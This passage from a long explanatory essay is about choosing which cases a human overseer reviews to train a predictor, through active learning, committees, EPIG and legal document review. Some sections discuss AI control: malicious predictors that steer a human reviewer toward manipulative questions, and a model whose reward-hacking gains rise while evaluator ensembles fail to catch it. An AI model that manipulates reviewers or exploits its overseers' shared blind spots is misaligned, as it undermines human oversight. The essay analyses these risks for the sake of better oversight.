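If tomorrow's posts have the same mix as today's, a random one has a 40% chance of using the slogan. A verdict on the slogan would remove one bit of doubt about it, so the EPIG of that verdict is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The EPIG of a verdict on a one-off post is zero.

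*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea behind EPIG to work by the physicist David MacKay in 1992. The idea is also close to Roy and McCallum's method. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, for classification, choosing the case with the highest EPIG is the same as choosing the one with the lowest expected future error, if a logarithmic penalty measures the error. Unlike Roy and McCallum, they can calculate the score from the joint forecasts of many versions of the model, without retraining for each possible answer.

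The table compares the scores for the invented example, on the assumption that the doubt about one-off posts is reducible but specific to each post, and that the 1% doubt about routine posts is noise.

| Group | Entropy of the forecast | BALD | EPIG | Loss avoided per later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases under one unsettled rule | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Cases that turn on unseen details | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
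| One-off cases | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine cases | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column includes the harm done by errors. If a mistake on a slogan post did 100 times as much harm, the loss avoided would rise to 20,000 a day, while the EPIG would still be 0.4 bits. A platform that knows how much harm each kind of error does should therefore weight the forecasts by that harm.

All 400 slogan posts have the same top score, so taking the 20 highest would mean asking the same question 20 times. After one verdict, the other 399 have an EPIG of zero. The system has to recalculate the scores after each verdict, or choose the 20 as a set and account for the overlap. Houlsby and colleagues say the best set is generally too hard to compute exactly, but they cite work showing that picking the best case one at a time can come close.

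The calculation also assumes that the predictor already treats the 400 posts as one question. If it treated each post as a separate question, a verdict on one would not change its predictions for the rest, and the verdict's EPIG would be zero. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also doesn't measure what a label teaches about a model's hyperparameters, which are settings such as how similar two cases must be for one to inform the other. When the predictor has few verdicts, it may be worth using a few reviews on pairs of similar posts to find out whether they get the same answer.

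More recently, *When, Where, How* (2026) applied EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data, which can use new labelled rows placed in their input without retraining. The method adds a candidate row with each possible label in turn and measures how much the forecasts for other rows change. The score is zero if and only if no possible label would change those forecasts. A language model that forecasts from a list of the overseer's past verdicts could use the same test, but it would have to run again for each possible verdict and each later case it checks.

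### When choosing beats random labelling

Choosing cases helps most when the informative ones are rare, as with Lewis and Gale's news topics. It can reduce accuracy when the unlabelled pool is large and messy. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that a model trained with BALD became less accurate as they enlarged the pool it could choose from, because a larger pool contains more obscure items and BALD favours them. The mix of cases the model had to predict stayed the same.

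They also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about pictures. BALD did no better than random selection until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool. The researchers attributed this to active learners selecting outliers that the model cannot learn. Filtering out these outliers beforehand is difficult because someone would have to know which cases are useless before the predictor has learned much. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest in pools with many irrelevant items and smaller when the pool matched the target cases.

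Google Research (2025) reported a far more favourable result, a reduction in a language model's training data by a factor of up to 10,000. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), describes the procedure. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds examples that lie close together but have opposite labels, and experts label only those. The model trains on the expert labels, and the process repeats five or six times.

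In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Agreement between a model with 3.25 billion parameters and the experts, corrected for chance, was then 55% to 65% higher. The factor of 10,000 refers to systems in production. In the experiments, the expert set would still be cheaper if each expert label cost 200 times as much as a crowd label.

joejoe1313 credits the gain to labelling close to the decision boundary instead of at random. But Google changed both the labellers and the choice of cases. The crowd-trained model may have done worse because crowd workers disagree with experts, however anyone picks the examples. Comparing the chosen cases with 450 random ones labelled by the same experts would separate the two effects. For an overseer, that is the comparison that matters, because every considered verdict comes from the same person and only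 the choice of cases can vary.

The boundary method has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. Posts whose verdicts depend on unseen details would lie where the clusters overlap, so the experts would keep labeling them. A platform could check for this with little extra work by setting aside some verdicts and testing whether training on the chosen cases improves forecasts of those verdicts more than training on the same number of random cases. It would need to repeat the test after replacing the predictor, since verdicts on cases selected using one model may be less useful for training another.

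### A few long deliberations or many short ones

So far, every verdict has taken the same amount of time. But the overseer could spend ten hours reviewing 20 posts for half an hour each, or 120 posts for five minutes each. Short reviews produce more labels but also more mistakes.

Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues let the learner decide when to interrupt the expert. For each document and each reading length of *k* words, they calculate

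learning value of the label − λ × k

where λ converts reading time into the same units as prediction error. The learner picks the document and length with the highest result, and the expert gives a best guess after reading that far. The experts in the tests were simulated: a classifier trained on more data labelled the first *k* words.

Reading only the first ten words of a film review (average length 239 words) gave the right label about 70% of the time, more than 15 percentage points below the accuracy from reading the whole review. Even so, the learner reached 65% accuracy after its expert had read only 5,000 words in ten-word pieces (about 500 labels), compared with 25,000 words when the expert read full reviews (about 105 labels). News stories gave a similar result. On messages about aircraft and cars, however, ten-word labels did worse than full reading, and 50-word labels did best.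 Longer reading also worked better when the expert could read more words in total, probably because the easy improvements had already been made and the remaining ones needed more reliable labels.

This supports short reviews only if their mistakes are mostly random. Suppose a one-minute look at a slogan post gives the considered verdict 70% of the time, and a 25-minute review gives it 98% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of 25 quick looks at different slogan posts would also be right about 98% of the time, and the quick looks would take the same 25 minutes in total. But if the head of policy misunderstands the slogan at first sight, all 25 quick looks will be wrong in the same way. The psychology research in the first section suggests that fast and considered judgments can differ systematically, and collecting more fast judgments doesn't remove an error they share.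 A predictor trained on fast judgments would get better at forecasting the overseer's quick reactions rather than the considered verdict.

Longer questions can also yield more information than a yes or no. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, note that a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. They choose questions by how many bits per second they expect to gain. Their task was to learn which words people find positive or negative. The answers came from simulated annotators, but the response times came from real participants.

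| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Each total is the product of the two middle columns. Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. An overseer who has already spent half an hour on a post could compare it with three similar posts in a few more minutes. The predictor would then learn where the line between them runs, as well as which side of it the one post falls on.

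Some platforms could also divide the work between people. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, assume that a label is more likely to be wrong if the labeller is less accurate or the classifier is less certain about the case. In one of their models, the chance of a wrong label is

e × (1 − a)

where *e* is the entropy of the forecast, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0.69, and *a* is the labeller's accuracy. They prove that giving the most uncertain cases to the most accurate labeller minimises the highest chance of error on any case. They also set a cap on that chance and drop any case that exceeds it. With a cap of 0.1, a post at 50% would need a reviewer who is right at least 86% of the time. Across most of their tests, which included warranty claims at Ford, this method had the best or nearly the best accuracy.

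The assumption fails for the slogan posts. The predictor is at 50% on them, but the overseer may find them easy to judge after looking up what the words mean. If no available reviewer met the cap, the method would discard the slogan posts along with the posts that depend on unseen details, even though a single verdict on the slogan is worth more than all the others combined. A platform would do better to measure how often reviewers err on each kind of post, although that means deciding some cases twice.

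How long to deliberate should also depend on how many later cases the verdict will decide. With the figures above, a one-minute look at the slogan leaves a 30% chance of choosing the wrong rule, for an expected loss of 120 a day across the 400 posts. The 25-minute review cuts that loss to 8 a day. Spending the same extra 24 minutes on a single post, where an error means a loss of 2, would reduce the expected loss by 0.56.

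## What does disagreement among several predictors reveal?

A platform could train several predictors, called a *committee*, on the same past verdicts and look for posts on which their forecasts differ. If one forecast is "remove" and another is "leave up", at least one is wrong, and a verdict from the head of policy will show which. Disagreement is good evidence that the predictors would learn something from a verdict, but agreement is much weaker evidence that their forecast is right.

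### Query by committee

The method dates from 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed asking about the inputs that split a committee in half. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with two members:

1. Keep every rule that fits all the verdicts so far.
2. When a case arrives, draw two of these rules at random and compare their answers.
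3. If the answers match, move on without asking.
4. If they differ, ask for the verdict and drop every rule that got the case wrong.

Suppose each post has a hostility score between 0 and 1, and the head of policy removes every post above a certain threshold. The predictor isn't given the threshold, so each possible threshold is a candidate rule. Once the head of policy has left up a post at 0.3 and removed one at 0.7, the threshold must lie between them. All the remaining rules agree on posts outside that range, so verdicts on those posts would add nothing. A verdict on a post at 0.5 halves the range, whichever way it goes. Ten verdicts chosen this way shrink the range from 1 to 1/1,024. If scores are evenly spread, ten verdicts on random posts leave a range of about 1/6 on average, because more and more posts fall outside it.

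Two random rules are most likely to differ on posts near the middle of the range, because those posts split the remaining rules almost evenly. The post that a two-member committee asks about will rarely be exactly in the middle, however. If a share *F* of the rules gives one answer, the chance that two random rules differ is 2*F*(1 − *F*), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% when 99% of the rules agree.

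Freund and colleagues proved that, for some families of rules, the number of verdicts needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Reaching a 0.01% error rate takes roughly twice as many verdicts as reaching 1%, while random selection on the threshold problem would need about 100 times as many. For one family of linear rules, each query yields at least 0.67 bits on average however many features a case has, while the information from a random example approaches zero as the number of features grows.

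The method works partly because it selects from cases as they arrive. Suppose there are two kinds of post, each with its own threshold. A learner designed only to eliminate as many rules as possible could request verdicts on the first kind forever. Each verdict would eliminate half of the remaining rules but provide no information about the second threshold. With a committee, disagreements about the first kind become rare as its threshold becomes clear, so most questions shift to the second kind.

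The rate of disagreement also estimates the error rate. If the true rule is equally likely to be any of those remaining, a randomly drawn rule is wrong exactly as often as two randomly drawn rules differ. Freund and colleagues use this to decide when to stop asking for verdicts. After 20 verdicts, a platform that wanted 95% confidence in an error rate below 1% would wait until the rules agreed on about 1,030 posts in a row, roughly one day's posts.

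Seung and colleagues considered it a drawback that disputed cases become harder to find as the predictors improve. For an overseer, this is an advantage, because the system does the searching and the overseer has fewer questions to answer. A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume that verdicts are noiseless and that the true rule is among those considered.

### Disagreement and shared doubt

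If verdicts are noisy, one wrong forecast is not enough reason to drop a member. The members then give probabilities, and the system needs a measure of how far they disagree. In 1999, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used *vote entropy* for this in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*. Each member votes for the answer it rates most likely. If *v*ⱼ is the share of votes for answer *j*, then

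vote entropy = −Σ *v*ⱼ log₂ *v*ⱼ

Vote entropy is zero when the vote is unanimous and one bit when it splits evenly between two answers. In their example, the members predict tosses of coloured coins. For the red coin, every member puts the chance of heads slightly above 50%, so they all vote heads and the vote entropy is zero. For the blue coin, some members put the chance slightly above 50% and others slightly below, so the vote entropy is at its maximum.

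The blue coin also shows a weakness of the measure, because the members' votes split evenly even though their forecasts are nearly the same. The table applies this to a committee of four on the invented platform.

| Kind of post | Members' forecasts of "remove" | Vote entropy | Average entropy of the members' own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New slogan | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Unseen details | 49%, 49%, 51%, 51% | 1 | 1.00 |
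| Unseen details, slight lean | 55%, 55%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Routine | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0 | 0.08 |

The first two rows have the same vote entropy, but the predictors would learn only from the slogan posts. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) separates such cases using the last column, the average entropy of the members' own forecasts. Its system, which chooses comparisons for training language models, discards a comparison if this average is above 0.87 bits, the entropy of a forecast of about 29% or 71%. BALD, from the previous section, subtracts the same average.

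This filter can also discard the cases that matter most. The table assumes that the members split over the new slogan, with two nearly certain each way, but predictors that have never seen the slogan might all give it 50%. Their forecasts would then look the same as those for a post with unseen details, even though one verdict on the slogan would settle the question. A committee detects reducible uncertainty only if its members extrapolate differently from the same verdicts. To encourage this, Singhal and colleagues start each member from different random weights and penalise it for moving far from them.

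### Predictors that fail only in rare situations

A predictor may be right almost all the time and still fail in a few important situations. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using people's time on the decisions where "getting feedback would most reduce our uncertainty" (quoted in Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). For example, a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder for the first time has no earlier case to go by.

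Christiano made the problem precise in *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable. Over any sequence of answers the predictor receives, its total log loss (a penalty, in bits, for giving the actual answer a low probability) is at most 10 bits higher than an acceptable predictor's. On a bad day, its expected loss over all the day's questions is at least one bit higher than an acceptable predictor's.

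If the person answers a random question each day, a bad day uses on average only 1/100,000 of a bit of that 10-bit allowance, so there could be a million bad days, or more than 2,700 years of them. Christiano gets a much better result for a predictor that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, provided that at least one in 1,000 of them, by weight, is about as good as the acceptable predictor. If the person always answers the question on which the hypotheses differ most, there are at most 1,000 bad days. Christiano doubts that any strategy could do better in the worst case, because there might be about 1,000 equally likely hypotheses that each make a single odd prediction, so that each answer rules out only one.

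A modern predictor is usually a single network with no such list. The system can detect that it predicted an answer badly, but it can't determine whether another predictor would have done better, because the answer may have been unpredictable. Christiano left this part of the problem open. Several separately trained networks are a rough substitute for the list, but nothing guarantees that any of them is right in the rare situations that matter.

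Jessica Taylor raised a different objection in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The paper considers *n* predictors, of which one is good and the others may be malicious. If the system searches for the most disputed question, a malicious predictor can get a strange, harmful question shown to the person just by disagreeing about it. The question might, for example, contain text written to manipulate the reader. Taylor therefore proposed that the system take questions in the order they arrive, ask the person only when predictors with good records disagree, and otherwise give the answer they agree on.

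Taylor's objection applies most strongly if the system can invent its own questions, which Christiano was willing to allow. If it can only choose from the day's 100,000, a malicious predictor can affect which real question the person answers but can't write one. Real cases are also more practical, because people may not be able to label invented ones. Freund and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train a network on handwritten characters by generating images for people to label, but many of the images were mixtures of characters that nobody could recognise.

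When verdicts are noiseless, Taylor's rule leads to at most *n* − 1 questions for *n* predictors, because each disputed question eliminates at least one of them. The system never gives a wrong answer, because it answers alone only when the good predictor agrees. With noisy verdicts, the rule needs a tolerance. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a version that answers if all the predictors with good records are within ε of each other, and notes that guarantees are hard to prove beyond small sets of predictors and linear predictors. A small ε also takes up a lot of the overseer's time. If one predictor correctly gives 50% for a type of case and another gives 60%, the overseer must give more than 200 verdicts on average before the evidence favours the first by 100 to 1.

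The argument that naturally arriving questions are safe is less convincing on a public platform, where anyone can write a post intended to mislead the reviewer. Taylor's rule only prevents the predictors from inventing such posts.

Taylor also concedes that predictors might disagree when the system can't easily stop to ask. A platform can usually hold a post back for a day, but a system driving a car can't wait for a person to deliberate. As a partial solution, Taylor suggests looking in advance for disagreements on questions that are likely to come up. The search would have to be weak and avoid examining the predictors' internal workings, or it could again find questions that a malicious predictor had planted. A weak search would probably find the disagreement over the slogan but miss a predictor that goes wrong in only one rare situation, which is the case Christiano was worried about.

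Disputed questions can also arrive faster than the overseer can review them. With 1,000 predictors, as many as 999 could arrive on the same day, which is 50 days' work for someone who can review 20 a day. Christiano's rule always stays within the review budget but can allow up to 1,000 bad days. Taylor's rule avoids bad days only if the overseer can answer whenever the predictors disagree.

### Imitators that ask when their models differ

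*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a system that handles disagreement by degrees. The system keeps a list of possible models of the person it imitates and updates their weights after every answer. Before each action, it consults the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models, so a smaller α lets in more models.

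For each action, the system takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. For example, three leading models might give "remove" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%. The lowest probability is 60% for "remove" and 10% for "leave up", so the system removes the post with probability 60%, leaves it up with probability 10%, and asks the overseer with the remaining 30%.

As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the system never takes an action by itself more often than the overseer would. If the true model starts with weight *w*, it always stays among the leading models with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of the system asking the overseer shrinks towards zero, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the overseer in charge remain unlikely with the system in charge. Earlier theory covered only environments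 that restart, such as one where a driving system gets a new car after every crash.

The limit on the number of questions is very loose. The sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12)

With two actions, *w* = 1/1,000, and α = 1/100,000, the chance of losing the true model is at most 1%, but the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Asking must eventually become rare, but the formula is not useful for estimating when.

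In a simulation, the system needed far fewer questions. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who each leave if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The system started with 531,441 possible models and ran for 32,768 steps, most of which required no recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked about 487 questions on average, and no client left. But one of the models was exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic when imitating a real person.

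Under this rule, the system also doesn't ask the overseer about cases where all the models share the same doubt. If every leading model gives a 50% chance of removal, the lowest probabilities for removing and keeping the post add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of asking. When the right decision depends on details the models don't have, the system would choose at random and be wrong half the time. It would remove posts about as often as the overseer does, but would often remove different ones.

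### Choosing comparisons for language models

In practice, people have most often used committees to choose *preference comparisons*, in which a person or a model says which of two outputs is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and three predictors learned to forecast their choices. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and said it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information.

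Recent results for language models are also mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for choosing which two responses to a prompt a language-model judge should compare. They used each set of labels to fine-tune a language model to write better responses, and separately to train a *reward model*, which forecasts which response the judge would prefer and so resembles an overseer's predictor. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on standard tests, where a perfect score is 1.

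| Pair chosen for comparison | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that each seem likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random. For the reward model it was better by 0.019, just short of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Pairs that could plausibly differ a lot in quality gave better results on both tests, perhaps because comparing two similarly good responses gives a noisy label. With the two rules that select such pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons led to better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in comparisons was smaller for reward models,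 which needed about 40,000 to match the original full dataset. An overseer who wants better forecasts should expect a benefit closer to the one for reward models.

Singhal and colleagues got better results by using disagreement to choose the prompts as well. For each prompt, their system generates 20 responses, and each committee member votes for the best one. Prompts with high vote entropy go to an expensive judge, and the committee labels the rest. The members learn only from the judge's labels, since training on their own labels could reinforce their mistakes. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the system matched the strongest earlier method with 18,300 judge labels instead of 27,300.

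They also sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random. Choosing by disagreement did better at every label budget they compared, averaged over three runs on a smaller model. This is good evidence that disagreement helped, but the judge was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and human verdicts are noisier. Turning off the filter for shared doubt made little difference, possibly because the judge's labels contained no noise for it to avoid.

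*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. When one small model learned from random pairs, some runs collapsed and its accuracy on general tests fell by about 10 percentage points on average, whereas with active selection its accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence against committees, because the selection rule didn't use one. It chose prompts with highly varied responses and then pairs with a large estimated difference in quality.

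*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a potential 1,000-fold reduction in the data needed. That figure comes from comparing a system that keeps learning from new labels and uses uncertainty to choose responses with one that learns from a fixed dataset, so it combines the effects of continuous learning and better selection. An overseer who already gives verdicts every day would gain only from the better selection.

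### Errors that every member shares

Predictors trained on the same verdicts can make the same mistakes. Suppose all the past verdicts treat a certain word as an insult, but the group it refers to has recently begun to use it with pride. Every predictor in the committee might give posts that use it this way a 98% chance of removal. The head of policy would leave those posts up, but because the predictors agree, the system never requests the verdict that would correct them.

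The error of member *i* can be written as a part *c* that all members share plus a part *e*ᵢ of its own:

error of member *i* = *c* + *e*ᵢ

The difference between two members' forecasts is *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, because the shared error *c* cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of models that judge other models' outputs. Their disagreement reflects errors specific to one judge, but not an error they all share. Averaging the forecasts reduces the individual errors but not the shared one, so disagreement is best at revealing the errors that averaging would reduce anyway.

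Making the members more varied helps to some extent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared groups of reward models that differed from the beginning of their training with groups that differed only in the last stage, fine-tuning. The first kind generalised better, and both did better than single models. But language models trained to score highly still produced outputs with faults that every reward model in the group missed. Many committees are less varied than these. Melikidze and colleagues' committee consists of small networks on top of a single frozen language model, so no member can use a distinction that the language model doesn't represent.

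Shared errors become more serious when something adapts to them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems by training on the approval of several evaluator models. Its accuracy rose at first but later fell while the approval kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. People who post on a platform can similarly learn which wording gets past every predictor.

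Shared errors also undermine the stopping rule from the theory. The disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the true rule is as likely as any other to be among those remaining. If every member is wrong about the reclaimed word, the platform could see 1,030 posts in a row without disagreement and conclude that its error rate is below 1%, even if far more than 1% of those posts contain the word. To discover the mistake, the overseer would have to review some posts on which all the members agree, such as a random sample.

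## When do preventing errors and improving the predictor call for different cases?

A review can prevent an error on the post in hand, and it can also improve the forecasts for later posts. Its total value is the sum of the two:

total value of a review = immediate value + learning value

The immediate value depends on how doubtful the forecast is and how much harm a mistake would do. The learning value depends on how many later cases resemble this one and whether the doubt about them is reducible. If the later cases are all alike, then

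learning value = number of later cases × loss avoided on each

Suppose the overseer can review one more case and must choose between case A, with the higher immediate value, and case B, with the higher learning value. B is the better choice if its lead in learning value is larger than A's lead in immediate value. On the invented platform, a post with unseen details has an immediate value of 1 and a learning value of 0. A slogan post has an immediate value of 0.5, but a verdict on it also avoids a loss of 199.5 on that day's other slogan posts.

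The learning value counts only later cases that the system will decide alone, because a better forecast prevents no error on a case the overseer will review anyway.

Customs officers face a similar choice when they decide which imports to inspect. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* that inspecting the most suspicious goods brings in extra duties immediately but may provide little information for updating the selection system as trade patterns change. Inspecting goods for which the system's predictions are uncertain can provide more. Using several years of records from three countries, they found that some inspections of these uncertain cases were necessary.

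### Four kinds of case

Some cases are highly valuable both for preventing errors and for improving the predictor. Suppose hundreds of users start sharing advice to take a large dose of a heart drug for anxiety, and some of the posts quote the advice only to warn against it. Leaving up the advice could kill someone, and so could removing the warnings. The head of policy reviews one post and decides that a post may stay up if the warning comes before the quotation. That decision prevents a potentially fatal error on the post and gives the predictor a rule for the others.

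Reviewing the post that may name a protected witness has high immediate value but almost no learning value. The head of policy calls the court, learns that the name belongs to someone else, and leaves the post up. The call may have prevented a serious mistake, but the same question won't come up again with later posts.

The new slogan is the opposite case. The head of policy learns that it is a football chant and leaves the post up. A mistake on that one post would have done little harm, but the same verdict applies to 400 posts a day.

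If the head of policy has already removed thousands of similar adverts for fake watches, reviewing another would do little to prevent errors or improve the predictor. The forecast for that advert is almost certainly right, and one more verdict would hardly change the predictor's forecasts.

### The example over a month

The table compares four ways of choosing the 20 daily reviews. It assumes that the same mix of posts arrives every day, the reviews take place before the system acts on the other posts, and the predictor retrains after each verdict. For the rule that picks the most uncertain forecasts, it also assumes that a slogan post happens to come first.

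| How the platform chooses 20 posts | Loss on day 1 | Loss on each later day | Loss over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate value | 285 | 285 | 8,550 |
| One slogan post, then highest immediate value | 86 | 85 | 2,551 |
| Most uncertain forecast | 131 | 130 | 3,901 |
| At random | 147 | 147 | 4,410 |

Ranking by immediate value picks one-off posts and posts with unseen details every day, because verdicts on them don't change the forecast for any other post. The slogan posts stay just below the cut-off and cause a loss of 200 a day for as long as the slogan lasts.

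If the overseer uses one review on the slogan, the predictor has to handle one more post with unseen details, which adds an expected loss of 1. But the loss on slogan posts falls from 200 to zero. The first day's total loss is then 86, with 81 from posts with unseen details and 5 from routine posts. From the second day, the overseer can use all 20 reviews on the posts with the highest immediate value, and the daily loss falls to 85.

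Reviewing the most uncertain forecasts also resolves the uncertainty about the slogan, but after that all the reviews go to posts with unseen details. The daily loss of 130 consists of 50 from the one-off posts, 75 from unseen details and 5 from routine posts. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same waste in fraud detection, where choosing cases by uncertainty can keep selecting those on which the investigators themselves disagree.

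Even random selection does better than ranking by immediate value, because 20 random posts almost certainly include one with the slogan. After that, random reviews prevent only about 3 errors a day.

A ranking by learning value alone would help only until the overseer has ruled on the slogan. After that, every remaining post has a learning value of zero, so the ranking gives no reason to choose the post about the protected witness over an advert for watches.

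### How long a verdict stays useful

The slogan review prevents the most loss if it comes first, but it breaks even the same day as long as one other slogan post is still waiting. If the overseer reviews the slogan last, after the system has acted on the other 399 posts, the day's loss is 285.5 instead of 86. The review then avoids a loss of only 0.5 that day and replaces a review that would have avoided a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile only if the slogan comes back. A 1 in 400 chance of one more day with 400 slogan posts is enough to break even.

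Most rules take more than one verdict to learn. Suppose a rarer slogan appears in four posts a day, with exceptions that the predictor can learn only from 12 verdicts. Until it learns them, each unreviewed post has an expected loss of 0.5. Reviewing all four posts avoids a loss of 2 a day but displaces four reviews worth 1 each, so the platform is worse off by 2 a day for three days. From the fourth day, it is better off by 2 a day because the predictor can handle the slogan without review.

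| How long the slogan lasts | Net saving from learning the rule |
|---|---|
| 3 days | −6 |
| 5 days | −2 |
| 6 days | 0 |
| 30 days | 48 |

The overseer should start on the slogan today if it belongs to an election campaign with a month left to run, but should review the posts with unseen details instead if the campaign ends in five days. Learning value shrinks towards zero as the end of any period approaches, so the overseer should then rank cases by immediate value.

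### Finding documents for a lawsuit

Legal document review is the best-studied test of this conflict. One side in a lawsuit may have to hand over nearly every document it holds on a subject. Lawyers label documents as relevant or not, and a classifier that learns from their labels picks what they read next.

Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated eight such reviews. The collections held about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.9% were relevant. Under one rule, the lawyers always read the 1,000 documents most likely to be relevant, and the classifier then retrained. Under another, they read the 1,000 documents the classifier was least certain about until training stopped, and then read the rest in order of likely relevance. Both rules started from the same 1,000 documents,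 found by keyword search.

The table adds up how many documents the lawyers had to read in each of the eight reviews to find 75% of the relevant ones. The totals include the documents used for training.

| How the lawyers' reading was chosen | Documents read |
|---|---|
| Likely relevance throughout | 75,000 |
| Uncertainty, stopping at the best point in hindsight | 83,000 |
| Uncertainty, stopping after 8,000 training documents | 133,000 |
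| Uncertainty, stopping after 2,000 training documents | 763,000 |
| Random training documents, stopping at the best point in hindsight | 365,000 |

In all eight reviews, ranking by relevance needed as few documents as ranking by uncertainty, or fewer. Cormack and Grossman attribute the difference to the aims of the two rules. Ranking by relevance is meant to find the relevant documents as soon as possible, while ranking by uncertainty is meant to build the best classifier. In these reviews, a person reads every document before it counts as found, so the classifier only sets the reading order. Better predictions save some reading but never replace a lawyer's decision on a relevant document. Because relevant documents are so rare, those ranked most likely to be relevant are probably also quite useful for training the classifier, which further reduces the conflict between the two aims.

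Ranking by relevance needs some relevant documents to start from. In one review, a random starting set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, and the lawyers had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. Uncertainty sampling from the same kind of start required reading 614,000.

Vares (2025), in *Autodiscover*, found a similar problem in screening scientific papers. A classifier based on links between papers got stuck when it started from a single relevant paper and always chose the paper it rated most likely to be relevant next. The classifier may be at fault rather than the ranking rule. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) improved their method so that it could start from one relevant document, and the new version beat the earlier one on the vast majority of topics.

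### When training costs more than reading

The 2014 comparison counts every document as equally expensive to read. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, point out that firms sometimes have senior lawyers label the training documents, at up to $1,000 an hour, and contract lawyers read the rest at perhaps $40. If a training document costs α and any other document costs β, then

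total cost = α × training documents + β × documents read afterwards

Yang and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles and emails in which the lawyers had to find 80% of the relevant documents. When α and β were equal, ranking by relevance throughout was cheapest, as Cormack and Grossman had found. Training on the most uncertain documents and then reading those most likely to be relevant cost 10% to 21% more. When training documents cost ten times as much as the others, this second method cost 22% to 40% less than ranking by relevance throughout.

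Most of that saving came from ending the expensive training early. On average, reviews saved even more by training on the likeliest documents and then switching to cheaper readers. Uncertainty sampling cost less only for some kinds of document. The next table shows how much it raised or lowered the cost compared with training on the likeliest documents, when both methods switched to cheaper readers at the best point in hindsight.

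| Type of subject, with training ten times as expensive | 160,882 articles | 804,414 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to classify, rare | +193% | +155% |
| Medium difficulty, common | −8% | −46% |
| Hard to classify, common | −11% | −22% |

These figures fit the formula for learning value. In a larger collection, or for a more common subject, a better classifier saves reading on more documents, so it can be worth the lawyers' time to train it on documents that are not relevant. For an easy, rare subject, a few examples produce a good classifier, and further training is almost entirely wasted effort. When there was no second phase in which to use the better classifier, uncertainty sampling never saved as much reading as it added.

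Both teams have a stake in the dispute. Yang and colleagues note that Cormack and Grossman have trademarked the name of their method and filed for patents. Lewis, one of Yang's coauthors, helped introduce uncertainty sampling in 1994. But the teams' results are compatible, and Cormack and Grossman now use different methods for different aims.

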